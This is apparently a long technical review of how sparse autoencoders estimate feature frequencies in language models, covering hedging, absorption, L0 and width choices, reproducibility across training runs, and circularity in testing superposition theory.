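The trained latents were mixtures with the predicted signs. When f₂ occurred only with f₁, the latent's similarity to f₂ was about a quarter of its similarity to f₁. This ratio is slightly higher than the formula gives, presumably because the encoder also picked up f₂.

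A hedged latent can fire at the right frequency even when its direction is wrong. In the second and fourth rows, the latent fires on the same inputs as a correct one would. In the third row, it also fires when f₂ occurs alone, which happens on 7.5% of inputs. An L1 penalty helps in this case because the extra firings increase the penalty. A coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing, while 0.001 did not. In the other two dependent cases, the mixing causes no extra firings, and a stronger penalty didn't remove it.

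Absorption gets worse as the dictionary widens, while hedging gets worse as it narrows. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. For a parent feature and its child, hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some of it.

Absorption and hedging can partly cancel. Matryoshka SAEs require the first few latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, which reduces absorption. But those latents act as a very narrow SAE, which increases hedging. In an example with one parent and three children, Chanin and colleagues got an almost perfect dictionary by giving the narrow part's loss a weight of 0.25. They also showed that no single weight can always balance the two errors for every feature.

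To look for hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. As a control, they continued training the original SAE on the same text without the new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents take over. The researchers measured how much of the change in the old latents' decoder directions lay along the new latents' decoder directions, and subtracted the amount expected from random directions.

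In Gemma 2 2B, this measure was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents responded to links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

L0 affected this measure much less than width did, although very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs. The measure detects only the mixing that extra latents can remove, so L0's small effect isn't strong evidence against the results on low L0. If a feature already has a latent that can't fire often enough, adding more latents may not help.

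Width also changes which L0 is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data. The directions were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average, though some hedging remained. At the best L0 for each width, latents fire on average 22% of the time (11/50) in the full dictionary and about 30% of the time (7.6/25) in the narrow one. If an SAE has too few latents, even a well-chosen L0 does not estimate how many features are active in the model.

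### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect sign of it. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions should overlap. The paper measures this overlap as the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the 50-feature example, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was also lowest near the true L0 when the researchers represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, which forced the features themselves to overlap.

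They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3.2 1B, at a range of L0 values. For both models, the curve of overlap against L0 had an elbow near an L0 of 200, below which the overlap rose quickly. Llama's curve had a clear minimum. Gemma's was almost flat over a wide range above the elbow, with its minimum somewhere in that range.

Performance on sparse probing also peaked near 200. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can detect a concept from only a few latents, and the benchmark had more than 100 such tasks. The agreement matters because the first measure uses only the dictionary, while sparse probing uses concepts that people have labelled.

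Most open-source SAEs have an L0 below 100, which the researchers consider too low. At a width of 32,768, the mean firing frequency is 0.15% with an L0 of 50 and 0.61% with an L0 of 200. If the researchers are right, much of the published data on firing frequencies comes from latents that mix several features, and multiplying the frequencies by four wouldn't correct the data.

They are cautious about using the overlap to choose an exact L0 because the minimum can be very broad. They recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low. Searching for the minimum automatically during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

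JumpReLU SAEs may partly avoid the choice. In the 50-feature example, a wide range of penalty coefficients gave an L0 close to 11. This makes sense if features are clearly either present or absent, because a threshold anywhere between the two levels gives the same firings. Language models may not have such a plateau in L0. In the JumpReLU settings that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used for GPT-2 Small, L0 doubled each time the coefficient was roughly halved. However, their L0 targets of 16 to 64 may all have been too low to reach a plateau.

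Results from another layer of Gemma 2 2B suggest that a common cutoff doesn't suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly activations there projected onto the dictionary directions. Latents that mix features should project moderately onto many unrelated inputs, which widens the central peak in the histogram of these projections. The peak was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate hump of strong projections had appeared. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features, which would make an L0 of 750 too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0.

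A single k probably doesn't suit every token either, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates the complexity of each input from its activations and gives more complex inputs a larger k. The researcher still chooses the smallest and largest k, so the mean firing frequency remains partly a design choice.

### How strong the case for a correct L0 is

With artificial data, a true L0 exists because the researcher chooses the features and how often each is active. For language models, the evidence for a true L0 comes from sparse probing and from overlap between latents, both of which can also reflect things other than the model's features.

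A dictionary with less overlap isn't necessarily more accurate. The proof that mixing raises the overlap assumes that the true features are at right angles, but related features in a language model may have similar directions. Absorption, which also gets worse at low L0, makes latents overlap too, as the parent and child example showed. The elbow near 200 is therefore decent evidence that something goes wrong at lower L0, but it doesn't show how much of the problem is hedging.

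Sparse probing is a weak test of whether latents match features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept the dictionary close to its random starting point. The restricted versions scored 0.69 on sparse probing, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. The L0 at which the score peaks may still be the most useful setting for detecting the probed concepts, but a good score can't establish that the latents are the model's own variables.

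Other measures of quality favour different settings. In Gao and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 Small, probing results improved and then worsened as k increased. Removing a single latent also had more targeted effects on the model's predictions at higher k, up to a point. But simple token patterns explained the latents' activations best when k was small.

An SAE trained with the true L0 may still not recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered only three, counting a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had got perfect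 results from BatchTopK, but with far fewer features in the same number of dimensions.

When feature frequencies ranged from about one in 300,000 to 6%, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. The SAEs still explained about 71% of the variance, so it was hard to tell from their reconstruction scores that most of the rarer features were missing.

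In a sweep over L0, a latent can also reach the correct frequency while firing on some of the wrong inputs. *SynthSAEBench* trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Raising L0 led to fewer missed firings but more false ones, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B. These two errors can cancel out in a latent's frequency, so matching a known frequency isn't enough to identify the right L0.

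## Whether any dictionary gives the model's own units

A dictionary's firing frequencies are the model's own only if its latents are what Leask and colleagues call a *canonical* set of units. Such a set is unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with nothing the model represents left out; and made of indivisible units, none of which is a combination of smaller ones. If two different dictionaries are equally good, they can give two different sets of frequencies for the model's features. An incomplete dictionary has no frequencies for the features it lacks, and a divisible unit has the frequency of a combination.

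### Completeness and stitching

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same L1 coefficient. To test whether the narrower SAEs were complete, they added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, a method they call stitching. If a new latent improves the reconstruction, it presumably carries information that the narrower SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the narrower SAE already had this information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They then replace the narrower SAE's corresponding latents with the new one.

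They couldn't test every combination, so they sorted latents by direction. A latent in the wider SAE counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the narrower SAE is at most 0.7. One novel latent at width 1,536 fires on "make sure". Its closest match at width 768, with a similarity of 0.35, is a latent for words like "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent fires, the narrower SAE's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The wider SAE's error rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

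By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel, and adding them all to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so the narrower SAE was incomplete. The widest one probably is too, because the error still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 at the last doubling of width. But extra latents can also reduce the error by describing noise, as in Makelov and colleagues' example of two clouds, so a falling error doesn't prove that the model has more variables to find.

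Stitching also explains how width affects L0. Adding a novel latent raises L0 by that latent's firing frequency and, in an SAE with a plain ReLU, leaves the other latents' frequencies unchanged. A swap usually lowers L0, because the incoming latents fire less in total than the ones they replace. In the GPT-2 SAEs, L0 rose from 35.2 at width 768 to 43.8 at 6,144, then stayed between 42.4 and 43.9 up to 98,304. It levelled off because the two effects nearly cancelled, so the plateau is not evidence that the model has about 43 features active per token. Across the full range of widths, the mean firing frequency of the latents fell from 4.6% to 0.045%.

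In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of this work, Bussmann and Leask built SAEs by adding novel latents from progressively wider dictionaries without replacing any. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Its mean firing frequency was therefore 1.05%, compared with 0.36% for the ordinary SAE. They did not change the encoder directions, so every latent fired on the same tokens as in its original SAE, and the threefold difference came entirely from which latents they kept.

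The rule for sorting latents is approximate. Of the 657 latents classed as novel, 29 made the reconstruction worse when added individually, while 281 of the other 879 improved it. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The share of latents counted as novel therefore depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

### Indivisibility and meta-SAEs

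Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It explained 55.47% of the variance of those directions.

One original latent responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE reconstructed its direction from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It broke a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the right latent from five. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

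The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width, which suggests that wide dictionaries partly recombine what narrower ones contain. If the Einstein latent is such a combination, its firings should also count towards "scientist" and "German", as with the "blue square" latent.

But the model might have a single variable for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for scientists and Germans because the three are related. The meta-SAE can't rule this out because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. It also leaves almost 45% of the variance unexplained, which may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. To find out, researchers would need to change each supposed component separately inside the model and see whether later layers respond.

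### Uniqueness across training runs

A simple test of uniqueness is to train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. Leask and colleagues did this as a control and found close agreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement. The largest study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. It calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. The table compares its results with those in *Position*.

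| Study | SAE | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, L1, 3,072 latents | Latents with a similar direction in the other run | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK, 32,768 latents | Latents whose encoder and decoder directions both match the same partner | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | As above | 30% |
| *Position* | Pythia-160M, TopK, 16,384 latents | Average similarity of paired directions | 0.80 |
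| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 latents | Stable latents | 52% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 0.80 is an average similarity, not a share of latents, and *Position* used the settings that gave each design its highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as width or k increased and rose with longer training. L1 SAEs also overlapped more than TopK ones, which helps explain why a small L1 SAE reached 94%.

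The studies disagree about which design is more reproducible. At similar sparsity, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 81% of latents in an L1 SAE as stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE, although the L1 SAE explained less variance (83% against 89%). *Position* found TopK more consistent than L1. Its L1 SAEs had more very rare latents, which lowered their average consistency.

More training doesn't seem to eliminate unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and few of those latents were stable. Stable latents therefore seem to depend on something GPT-2 learned, not just on how the SAEs were trained.

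Latents that reappear across training runs can still fail to match the model's own units. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 in their TopK SAEs, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%. By this measure the lowest k is best, but SAEs with too low an L0 can mix correlated features, and they may learn similar mixtures in every run. Runs can also agree because they share starting weights. According to Shi and colleagues, the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, a design meant to improve reproducibility, came from giving every run the same starting dictionary. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs had started from the same seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect the shared seed.

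### Are the unstable latents the rare ones?

On average, yes. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. *Position* reports how similar paired latents were at different firing frequencies:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
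| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest latents are the least reproducible, but there are so few of them that excluding them would remove little of the disagreement between runs. If we multiply each group's shortfall from perfect similarity by the number of latents in it, about 60% of the total comes from the middle frequency group.

Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often appeared in all nine of their SAEs, and those that fired least often appeared in only one. Between these extremes, though, many latents without a match fired more often than latents found in all nine, so firing frequency alone doesn't reliably predict whether a particular latent will reappear.

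The unstable latents contribute little to L0. They made up 9.8% of latents in the GPT-2 SAEs and were each active on 0.18% of tokens, so they supplied about 3 of the 64 latents active on a token. The stable latents supplied about 38. The remaining 23 came from latents that reappeared in some runs but not others, and their frequencies depend partly on the seed.

Unstable latents may still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by one run's unstable directions also accounted for most of the variation among another run's. Different runs seem to cover roughly the same region of activation space with different latents.

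They reproduced this effect on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Across training runs, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but similar latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each of the 20 had a definite frequency, but researchers couldn't have measured it reliably from the latents of a single run.

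### The case for convergence

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best recent case that dictionaries converge on the model's own units. They assume that a model builds each activation vector from n features, with at most K active at a time, and that the feature directions are distinct enough for the feature values to be recovered from the vector. They also assume that every set of K features occurs together in a wide enough range of strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than n latents would need at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

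The "blue square" dictionary doesn't contradict this, even though it describes every input with one active latent instead of two, because the features in that example don't combine freely. No input is both blue and red, and each feature has only one strength. If blueness and squareness could vary in strength independently, a single "blue square" latent couldn't reconstruct every mixture. The proof therefore applies to a model whose features combine freely, and nobody has shown that a language model's features do.

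A second theorem covers SAEs that are too narrow to hold every feature. With the right sparsity setting, an SAE of width M recovers the features that are common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features outside the M most common. A wider SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guarantee covers on the order of √M features, or about 360 at a width of 131,072. In their simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

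The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072, raising k from 32 to 128 as the width grew. About 70% of the directions at width 4,096 had a match in every wider SAE, and the more common ones were more likely to persist. Matching latents by their activations instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. This is good evidence for a shared core, but that core of about 2,900 latents is only 2% of the widest dictionary.

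An informal tally in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* had suggested that latents persist less often across SAE sizes in language models. Only 7 of 22 safety-related latents from the narrowest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE had a counterpart among those listed for the widest. A commenter objected that the published lists weren't exhaustive, so the other 15 may have counterparts that weren't listed.

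Peng and colleagues also predicted that general latents lost to splitting would return in wide enough dictionaries. They tracked a latent for the prefix "a" and measured how often it fired on inputs with four longer prefixes:

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, the latent's firing frequency would make the prefix "a" look much rarer than it is, while the other two widths would give nearly the right frequency. The dip disappeared when the researchers gave the narrower SAEs the larger k of the widest ones, so it seems to have come from setting k too low. Leask and colleagues had kept L0 near 43 while widening their SAEs, which may be why they found so many compositions.

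It isn't clear how far these results apply to language models' token activations, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing this. They also found that SAEs of the same width shared only 26–59% of their directions when trained on different collections of text. Even if larger dictionaries converge, the training text determines which features they recover first.

### Choosing a dictionary by description length

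Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed reconstruction error. To transmit one token's active latents, we have to say which ones are active and give their values. This takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ M) bits

where M is the width and B is the number of bits per value. Lowering L0 shortens the message, but a wider dictionary needs more bits to identify each latent.

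For a GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation vector would take 5,376 bits, and a dictionary with one latent for every possible input would take 13,993. The comparison is tilted toward the SAE because it explains 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are exact. Even so, the criterion gives a reason to reject the extremely wide dictionaries that would score best on sparsity alone.

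Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs by description length on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the widest and sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits, while the narrowest had latents that looked like small fragments. An SAE of intermediate width and sparsity gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. People would probably choose strokes as the natural units too, but the result is for one chosen level of error, and latents from a language model can't be checked by eye in this way.

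A short description doesn't always give the right frequencies, as the earlier example of two strongly correlated features showed. Absorption is also a problem. Suppose "animal" is present on 4% of tokens and "bird" on 1%, always together with "animal". Encoding only which latents are active takes 0.323 bits per token if both latents have the correct frequencies, but 0.275 if the "animal" latent is inactive on birds. The criterion therefore favours absorption as long as the code treats each latent separately.

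Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code that sends "bird" only after "animal". This always takes fewer bits than the version with absorption, but in our example the difference is only 0.2747 versus 0.2752 bits. Such a small difference probably wouldn't determine which real dictionary is chosen, even though the two versions give different frequencies for "animal".

### Matryoshka SAEs

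Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective instead. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points, such as the first 1,000 and the first 5,000. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the latents before each cut-off:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the chosen cut-offs. A general latent near the start has to cover even the cases that a specific latent further along also covers, because one of the reconstructions doesn't include the specific latent.

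Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, but in the Matryoshka SAE a parent feature's latent kept firing when a child feature was present, so the latent's frequency would be close to the parent feature's true frequency. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and less similar decoder directions, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

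The tree experiment used data with a real hierarchy and as many latents as there were features. With a language model, researchers have to choose the cut-offs without knowing whether such a hierarchy exists. Shi and colleagues also object that the nesting builds in a hierarchy without showing that the model uses it. Early latents are also prone to hedging, and Matryoshka SAEs did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had no hierarchy.

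### Three views of what an SAE finds

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit their task. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a list of the units the model itself uses. This approach makes sense for detecting concepts or steering a model, where we can try several widths and keep the one that works best. In Leask and colleagues' probing tests, the effect of width varied from dataset to dataset. The approach is less helpful for measuring feature frequency, because we have no score for whether the frequencies are right.

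*Position* replies that even a practical decomposition is more valuable to science if its parts are stable, and that careful training can make many of them stable. Together with Peng and colleagues' results, this makes it reasonable to hope that better objectives and settings will lead to a common set of latents. But SAEs could also converge across seeds or widths because they all share a bias.

Others look for stability in groups of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found it in subspaces, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found it in groups of latents that tile a manifold. But it is hard to measure how often a group is active unless the group is small and well defined. In the GPT-2 study, the unstable latents spanned a space whose effective dimension was about 60% of the model's. Nearly every activation vector would have some component in a space that large, so we'd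 need another rule to decide when the group counts as active.

All three views rely heavily on comparing decoder directions. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and even a much closer match doesn't guarantee similar firing. The direction of the "a" latent at width 2,048 was made up mostly of the "a" latent's direction at width 131,072, with a coefficient of 0.92. The two would easily count as a match, yet the latent in the narrower SAE fired on 24% of "ab" inputs, while the one in the wider SAE fired on 95%.

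Interventions provide better evidence about which latents affect the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, more than enough to offset the unstable latents' lower firing frequency. Removing the stable latents made GPT-2's predictions much worse than removing the unstable ones did. This is a good reason to put more weight on stable latents, but it doesn't show that each one is a separate variable in the model's computation, because removing a latent that mixes several important features would also make the predictions worse.

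## Whether sparse autoencoders can test superposition theory without circularity

Researchers designed SAEs to find features in superposition. If they then use an SAE to measure how rare and important a model's features are, and check whether the model stores those features as superposition theory predicts, some of the agreement may come from the SAE. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Superposition theory predicts how a network represents a feature from the feature's frequency and importance.
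2. In a language model, researchers estimate both quantities from an SAE's latents.
3. The design of an SAE assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, from a set with more directions than dimensions.
4. Training forces the latents to be sparse, through a penalty or a fixed k.
5. An SAE will therefore tend to return sparse latents with overlapping directions whether or not the model has features like that, so some agreement with the theory is guaranteed.

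The third premise is not in dispute. Bricken and colleagues looked for a sparse decomposition with more directions than neurons because superposition implies one, and *Llama Scope* gives the same motivation. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) links the SAE's linear decoder to the hypothesis that features are directions, and the choice of a width greater than the number of dimensions to superposition.

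The guarantee is only partial, because researchers choose the width and often L0, but not the reconstruction error, the shape of the frequency histogram, or how removing a latent changes the model's predictions.

Theorems about when SAEs work can't remove the circularity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that each feature is zero with probability S and that features are mixed linearly, as in the superposition hypothesis. Such an analysis can show that an SAE would find the features if the hypothesis were true, but it can't show that the hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues also cite results in which SAEs recover the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. If so, we would need to know that features are sparse enough before we could trust an SAE's measurement of their sparsity.

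The definition of a feature doesn't easily remove the circularity either. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They called this slightly circular, but it doesn't mention SAEs. Bricken and colleagues later gave a reason to doubt that language models would ever dedicate neurons to single features. Suppose four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token, and a network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The network does better with the mixed neuron, even though there is no superposition.

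### Two features in one dimension

A simple calculation shows how much the measured frequency matters. Two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each active with probability p, and when active they take a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Errors on x₁ have importance 1, and errors on x₂ have importance r < 1. The network has a single dimension, which it can use to store both features as h = x₁ − x₂ or to store x₁ alone.

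Sharing causes errors only when both features are active. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.3, then h is 0.5. The readout gives 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so both are too low by 0.3. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values, whose average square is

∫₀¹ 2m²(1 − m) dm = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are active with probability p², so sharing costs p²(1 + r)/6. Dropping the less important feature costs r times its average square, or rp/3. Sharing is therefore cheaper when p(1 + r) < 2r, which means

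r > p / (2 − p)

When the features are active a small fraction p of the time, the boundary is about p/2. It is 0.053 when p is 10% and 0.013 when p is 2.5%.

These figures depend on the setup. A network with a bias can output the dropped feature's average value instead of zero, which raises the boundary at 10% to 0.057. The distribution of feature values matters more. Shi and colleagues analyze a version in which the features are equally important and each is either 0 or 1. Making their importance unequal gives a boundary of p/(1 − p), about twice as high as before. Both calculations also compare only a few candidate solutions. Shi and colleagues mention an exact calculation by Tom McGrath in which a network without a bias can instead store both features along the same direction, and so confuse them, when both are common and important.

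If the two features have different frequencies, p₁ for the more important feature and p₂ for the other, the boundary depends only on p₁. Sharing gives a loss of p₁p₂(1 + r)/6, and dropping the less important feature gives a loss of rp₂/3. When these are set equal, p₂ cancels and the boundary is r = p₁/(2 − p₁). If an SAE splits the more important feature into four equal latents that never fire together, the predicted boundary falls about fourfold. Splitting only the less important feature does not change the boundary.

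Splitting can also change the measured importance. In the toy loss, importance is a weight on each squared error, so a quarter of a feature has the same importance as the whole. But if a researcher measures importance as the total rise in loss over a corpus when a latent is removed, a quarter of a feature has a quarter of the importance. The table shows the true value of r above which the researcher would predict sharing, if both features are really active 10% of the time.

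| Features that the SAE splits into four | Importance measured per firing | Importance measured as total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Only the less important one | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| Only the more important one | 0.013 | 0.0032 |
| Both | 0.013 | 0.013 |

If r is really 0.03, the network should drop the less important feature. But a researcher whose SAE had split the other feature would predict sharing. When the network dropped the feature, the theory would seem to have failed even though it was correct. Dividing the total effect by the firing frequency would turn the last column into the middle one, but the error from the frequency would remain.

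With many features, their frequency p also affects how much a network gains from superposition. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds for a variant of the toy model in which all features are equally important and the readout raises values to an odd power instead of using ReLU. They measure how far the loss can fall below that of a network that always outputs zero. With d dimensions and no overlap between directions, the reduction is on the order of pd. With superposition and a cubic readout, it is at least on the order of the smaller of pd³ and dp^(1/3).

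When p is above 1/d³, superposition improves the reduction by a factor of at least about p^(−2/3), ignoring constants. Underestimating p fourfold would make that factor about 2.5 times as large. When p is below 1/d³, the factor is about d² regardless of p. For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 1/d³ is one in a billion, so most measured features would be in the range where frequency matters. But the bounds are looser in that range, and how the gain behaves there is still unclear from simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions.

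An SAE also can't identify the features that a model drops, which a researcher would need to locate the boundary between dropped and represented features. A dropped feature adds nothing to the activation vector, so no latent can represent it. The researcher would need a list of possible features from another source. Even then, a missing latent wouldn't prove that the model had dropped the feature. For example, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary lacked latents for some London boroughs that the model knew.

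### Importance as an SAE shows it

Researchers have studied how to measure feature importance less than how to measure frequency, and SAEs may distort importance more. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures importance by each latent's share of total activation, on the grounds that the L1 penalty makes latents share a limited amount of activation. But this share is proportional to how often a latent fires times its average value when it fires, so we would expect it to correlate positively with firing frequency even if frequency had nothing to do with how useful the features were to the model.

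The budget argument also concerns usefulness for reconstruction, but a large activation that helps the SAE reconstruct the vector needn't help the model predict the next token. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations used two. Disrupting the direction after the first token barely changed the output, although a researcher would have judged it very important from the number of latents or the amount of activation.

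SAEs can also miss features. Makelov and colleagues found that when two variables both mattered for a task, SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. They call this feature occlusion. The other variable would have no latent, so we couldn't use the SAE to estimate its importance or frequency.

Removing a latent and measuring the change in the model's loss comes closer to what the theory needs, but it measures the benefit of the feature as the model currently represents it, including any interference. Elhage and colleagues meant the benefit of representing the feature accurately. That benefit could be much larger than the measured one for features the model represents poorly, and those features matter most for finding the boundary between features that share dimensions and features the model drops. Absorption adds another error, because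 removing a general latent has no effect on tokens where a specific latent has taken its place.

### Three claims under test

Testing superposition theory can mean testing whether activations are sparse sums of directions, whether features have particular frequencies, or whether the geometry of the directions follows from frequency and importance. Circularity affects each test differently.

Circularity moderately weakens SAE evidence for the claim that activations are sparse and linear. An SAE's output is sparse and linear by design, so its form is not evidence for the claim. Good reconstruction from few latents is some evidence, but an SAE can also reconstruct structures that don't fit the claim. Shi and colleagues discuss language models that represent days and months as positions on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Swapping in another position changed the models' answers on two simple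 tasks, so the models seem to use the circles. An SAE can still reconstruct such a circle with latents that each cover part of it. Researchers dispute whether the circle is a basic feature or a compressed arrangement of simpler ones, and the SAE's output wouldn't settle it.

Claims about particular frequencies are the most vulnerable to circularity, because an SAE's width and L0 fix the mean frequency and also affect which latents exist. Some of the pattern does seem to come from the data. Peng and colleagues compared their SAEs with k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters. The k-means clusters kept shrinking as their number grew, but the wider SAEs had about as many common latents as the narrower ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. If the wider SAEs were only cutting the same data into finer pieces, the common latents should have disappeared. Part of the difference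 may come from the sparsity setting, though, since k also rose with width. The result is better evidence for a stable group of common latents than for any exact frequency.

A single distortion in an SAE can change both the frequencies and the directions used to test the claim about geometry, although having both makes this claim look easier to test. Suppose the network with three colours and three shapes represents these six features along six directions at right angles, so there is no superposition. An SAE with nine latents has one for each combination. Its "blue square" direction lies halfway between blue and square, and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of the four other latents that share its colour or shape.

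Researchers often measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself by its capacity. For directions of length one, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosine similarities between the feature's direction and every direction, including itself. A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has 0.5. For "blue square" it is

1 / (1 + 4 × 0.5²) = 0.5

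Someone relying on the SAE would therefore conclude that the network stores nine features in six dimensions, each active on a ninth of inputs and each with half a dimension to itself. The network actually stores six features, each active on a third of inputs and each with a whole dimension. The latents are rarer than the features and overlap more. Superposition theory predicts roughly this relationship between rarity and overlap, but here both differences come from the SAE's dictionary.

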